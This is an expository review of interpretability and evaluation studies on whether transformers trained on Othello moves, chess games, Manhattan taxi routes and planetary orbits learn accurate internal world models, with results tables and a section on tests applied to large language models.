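Vafa's tests from 2024 use only the network's outputs. Suppose two taxi routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. The same turns are legal after both, so a network that keeps track of the corner should allow the same continuations. The compression score measures how consistently it does. The distinction scores measure whether it separates routes that end at different corners, using continuations that are legal from only one of them. These tests are similar to sorting histories into causal states, but they depend on which futures are possible instead of how probable they are. The researchers have to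 set a probability below which a continuation counts as forbidden, and they used 1 percent in the main experiments.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a network learns something new by fine-tuning it on a few examples of a quantity that depends only on the true state. Many rules fit a few examples, so the network's answers to other inputs show which rules it tends to learn. If it has learned the states, it should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and often different answers for histories that lead to different states. A failure could mean that the network does not represent the states, or that it represents them in a form that fine-tuning does not readily use.

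### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists that give the square of each move but never the colours on the board.

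The table shows how often the network's top prediction was illegal, and how many squares a small neural network misread when the researchers trained it as a probe on the best layer:

| Training games | Illegal predictions | Squares misread |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| About 112,000 championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| 20 million games of random legal moves | 0.01% | 1.7% |

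Memorising games cannot explain these results. When Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, the network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

They then edited the activations to change the probe's output for one square. This reduced the network's average number of errors in predicting the altered board's legal moves from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked equally well for boards that cannot occur in a real game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network evidently used its representation of the board to predict moves.

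Linear probes had failed, misclassifying at least 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explain why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Li's probes classified discs as black or white, but the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc therefore changes category at every turn. When Nanda and colleagues used "mine" and "yours" as the categories instead, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. They could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which worked as well as Li's more complicated edits. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong variable.

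In these experiments, the network that predicted best also represented the board most accurately. But Li and colleagues changed both the number and the kind of games at once and kept the network's size fixed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

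### Many local rules

A network can represent the board correctly without having learned the general rules of Othello. If it predicted moves by first working out the board, the complete board should be readable in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues often found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves were readable first. They suggest that the network has simpler methods for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use several methods together.

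The network also seems to work out the board from many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one neuron from earlier work that responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, but if D4 is empty, for example, the move traps nothing along that row. The rule also applies only to these squares, whereas a general rule would cover the same pattern anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT can represent the state of the game accurately even though it computes that state from many special cases.

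The fine-tuning test gave a less favourable result. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few of them, and scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for histories that led to the same board (0.70 for the trained network, 0.71 for the untrained one). It was worse at separating different boards (0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network).

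The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. Such a board is enough to predict the next move but not always the ones after it.

These results can be reconciled with those from Nanda's probes. A network may represent the whole board but give most weight to the features that decide the next move, and fine-tuning on a few examples would then learn to use those features first. The test is also very demanding, because random labels can differ between almost identical boards, and even a network that represented the board perfectly would probably give similar answers for similar boards.

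Networks that predict equally well can differ on this test. Vafa and colleagues trained several network designs on a simpler world, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Every design's top prediction was always a legal move. But the transformer scored 0.48 for treating histories that end at the same position alike, while an LSTM, whose memory has a fixed size, scored 0.78.

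### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess models by searching for legal games that lead them to predict illegal moves. They trained one 86-million-parameter model for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the three largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time.

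The strongest attacker always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games against every model trained on random games, but in just under 40 percent against a model trained to predict the next token in 16 million human games. When the games began with 60 random moves instead of openings from the training data, its success rate against that model rose to 86 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had looked reliable because it steered games towards familiar positions.

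Models trained on more data made illegal moves in fewer games. Against an opponent that moved at random, models trained to predict the next token made an illegal move in 95 percent of games after training on 500,000 random games, and in 67 percent after training on 10 million. Balogh and Jelasity did not vary model size.

They also conclude that the board a probe can read from a model has little effect on most models' moves. When they chose the opponent's moves to make the probe as wrong as possible, the models often made fewer illegal moves than against a random opponent. When the models trained on the most data did make illegal moves, most of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read. Training a model to track the board alongside its main task barely helped.

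Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, by which point a network may already have used its internal board to work out its next move. Their finding may therefore be compatible with the Othello edits, despite the apparent conflict. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting the edits in a middle layer, where a change can still affect later calculations. The chess study is stronger evidence that these models break the rules than that they ignore their internal boards.

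### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment in 2024, Vafa and colleagues turned the map of Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of turns, such as north and then north-east. One dataset contained the shortest routes and another the shortest routes after random changes to the streets' lengths. The third contained random walks. The researchers trained a small and a large transformer on each dataset and analysed whichever predicted unseen routes better:

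| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Intersections read correctly by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
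| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

In the last two rows, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a roadblock. They also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model, using real streets wherever the routes allowed. It had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

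The kind of route in the training data seems to matter more than scale. The model trained on noisy shortest routes had ten times as much data and 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on shortest routes, yet it handled detours no better. Random walks cover many more ways through the city, including wrong turns. The results for Othello were similar. Li's model trained on random games did well in both the compression and detour tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly in the compression test and failed immediately in the detour test.

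A model of shortest routes could have no excess loss and still fail after a detour, because routes with wrong turns never occur in its training data. It would also give near-zero probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way, and the distinction test would count these as errors. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where next-token training on good games does not separate illegal moves from bad ones. The lack of wrong turns in the training data explains the low compression scores less well, because the shortest way from a corner to a destination is the same however the taxi reached that corner.

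Longer training also helps. Vafa and colleagues trained on each route once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that this was too little for the model to converge, so they trained on the random walks six times. They also tested an additional objective called next-latent prediction, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next last-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. If both these predictions and the next-token predictions are perfect, the activations must be a belief state, because they contain everything needed to predict each later token in turn.

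| Training on random walks | Compression score | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, once through the data (Vafa) | 0.50 | 74% |
| Next token, six times through the data | 0.65 | 85% |
| Next token and next latent, six times | 0.71 | 95% |

The two papers' figures are only roughly comparable. But within Teoh's study, all the models chose legal next turns 100 percent of the time on ordinary routes, so that test could not show which had the better map. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on web text, next-latent prediction raised perplexity from 10.52 to 10.83, increasing the loss by 0.029 nats. If next-latent prediction improves the internal states of language models too, the improvement will not show up in their next-token loss.

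### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map inside Vafa's random-walk model. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90 percent of the time whether the taxi was there. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, the model responded at least once with the turn that led from the new position to the destination.

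The model also represented the streets, though less clearly. Beckmann and colleagues activated the representation of an intersection, supplied a turn, and looked for the intersections whose representations grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 percent of streets and in the top five for 93 percent. The model represented the direction of the destination as well. When the researchers removed this "goal compass", the taxi's turns remained legal, but it rarely reached distant destinations.

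They trace the failures to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model represents intersections in superposition, with 90 percent of their variation in only 244 dimensions, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the signal for another intersection can exceed it and lead to an illegal turn. This happens most when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1 percent of the training distribution but 5.4 percent of the test used for Vafa's map. Strengthening the signal for the true position, or removing the interference, prevented most of the illegal turns.

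This account also changes the meaning of the compression score, which seems to have measured how difficult the rest of the journey was. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model represented the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

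Vafa's practical conclusion still holds, because a navigation system that loses its place is unreliable even if its map is correct. But the outputs could not show whether the model's map was wrong or the model had lost its place on it. Beckmann's analysis also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations in the taxi model, but that a probe can still tell them apart. This casts doubt on one interpretation of the Othello results, because a model that groups states by their legal moves may still represent the individual states.

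Beckmann and colleagues also followed one model through training. Its representations of legal turns and the destination's direction matured before its representation of the exact position. Different parts of a world model can therefore improve at different times while a single loss curve falls.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them by a force. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would also go from describing them to learning the force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. They encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each covering a narrow range of values. The predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999.

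They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five formulas did not include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was used on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

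The comparison was not entirely fair, because the comparison model received each planet's mass as an input, while the orbits contain almost no direct information about it. A heavier planet feels a stronger force but is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. This missing information could explain errors in the size of the force, but not in its direction, which is always towards the sun.

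In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues divided space into tokens. At the start of training, neighbouring positions have unrelated representations, so the model must learn which positions are close together. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the representations in Vafa's model with an R² of only 0.86. A network cannot calculate distances or forces unless it represents positions accurately.

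Liu and colleagues studied how such a map forms with small transformers trained on a single oscillating coordinate. With D training tokens and V possible positions, the error of the map followed:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of positions takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Adding data improved the map, although the gains shrank as the dataset grew. Widening the representations stopped helping beyond about eight dimensions.

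They then removed the tokens and trained transformers to predict the coordinates of simulated planets directly, adding noise to the past positions so that errors would not build up. The result depended on how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read the force and the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error over many steps |
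|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The network with more context predicted better but represented the force less precisely. An ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than a force calculated from two, so in this case the lower error came with Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse rather than Newton's description of the force that produces it.

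The difference would matter if something pushed the planet. The planet's new path would depend only on its position and velocity after the push, which can be worked out from two later positions. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their evidence comes from probes, so it is also uncertain how far each network uses the quantities it represents.

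### When prediction led to the right variables

Networks learned the right states most reliably when their training data covered many of them, as random games and random walks do. Skilled games and efficient routes leave out most of what the rules allow, so a network can predict them well without learning what happens in other situations. More data helped in chess, and longer training helped with the taxi routes. None of these studies tested whether changing network size alone improved the internal model, so they offer little direct evidence about the effect of size.

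The variable also has to be useful for prediction. Othello-GPT needs the colours of the discs to find legal moves, but a network can predict an orbit without computing the force. Even when a variable was useful, networks often computed it with local rules or stored it in ways that failed in unusual situations.

These worlds also differ in what a model can learn about causes from the data. In the games and taxi routes, every token is an action, and no hidden factor affects which actions are legal. Predicting what can follow a move is therefore the same as predicting what the move would make possible, so the gap between seeing and doing in the barometer diary does not arise. The orbit data contain no actions, because nobody intervened on the planets, and good prediction did not by itself lead to the force law. One such world is too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the theorems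 on learning from passive data.

### From toy worlds to large language models

Text is a less complete and reliable record than a list of legal moves, and it covers far more subjects. The taxi model had about 330,000 parameters for every intersection in Manhattan, far more than a language model has for each fact. But a language model's training text can state Newton's law, while the orbit model had to infer it from positions.

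Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats to apply their 2024 tests to language models. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" imply the same full arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression score | Distinction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
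| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The larger Llama model was clearly better at telling different situations apart, but the difference in compression was within the margin of error. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but still often treated equivalent descriptions differently. These models are several generations old. Beckmann's findings also suggest being cautious about concluding from such scores that a model has no coherent internal state.

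*From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict what happens next in text-based environments. Accuracy improved with data and model size. In a simulated online shop, accuracy rose until about 70,000 training examples, and in a more varied set of software tools it was still rising at 160,000. But these results measure accuracy one step ahead, and the taxi models scored nearly 100 percent on that kind of test even when a few detours were enough to make them fail.
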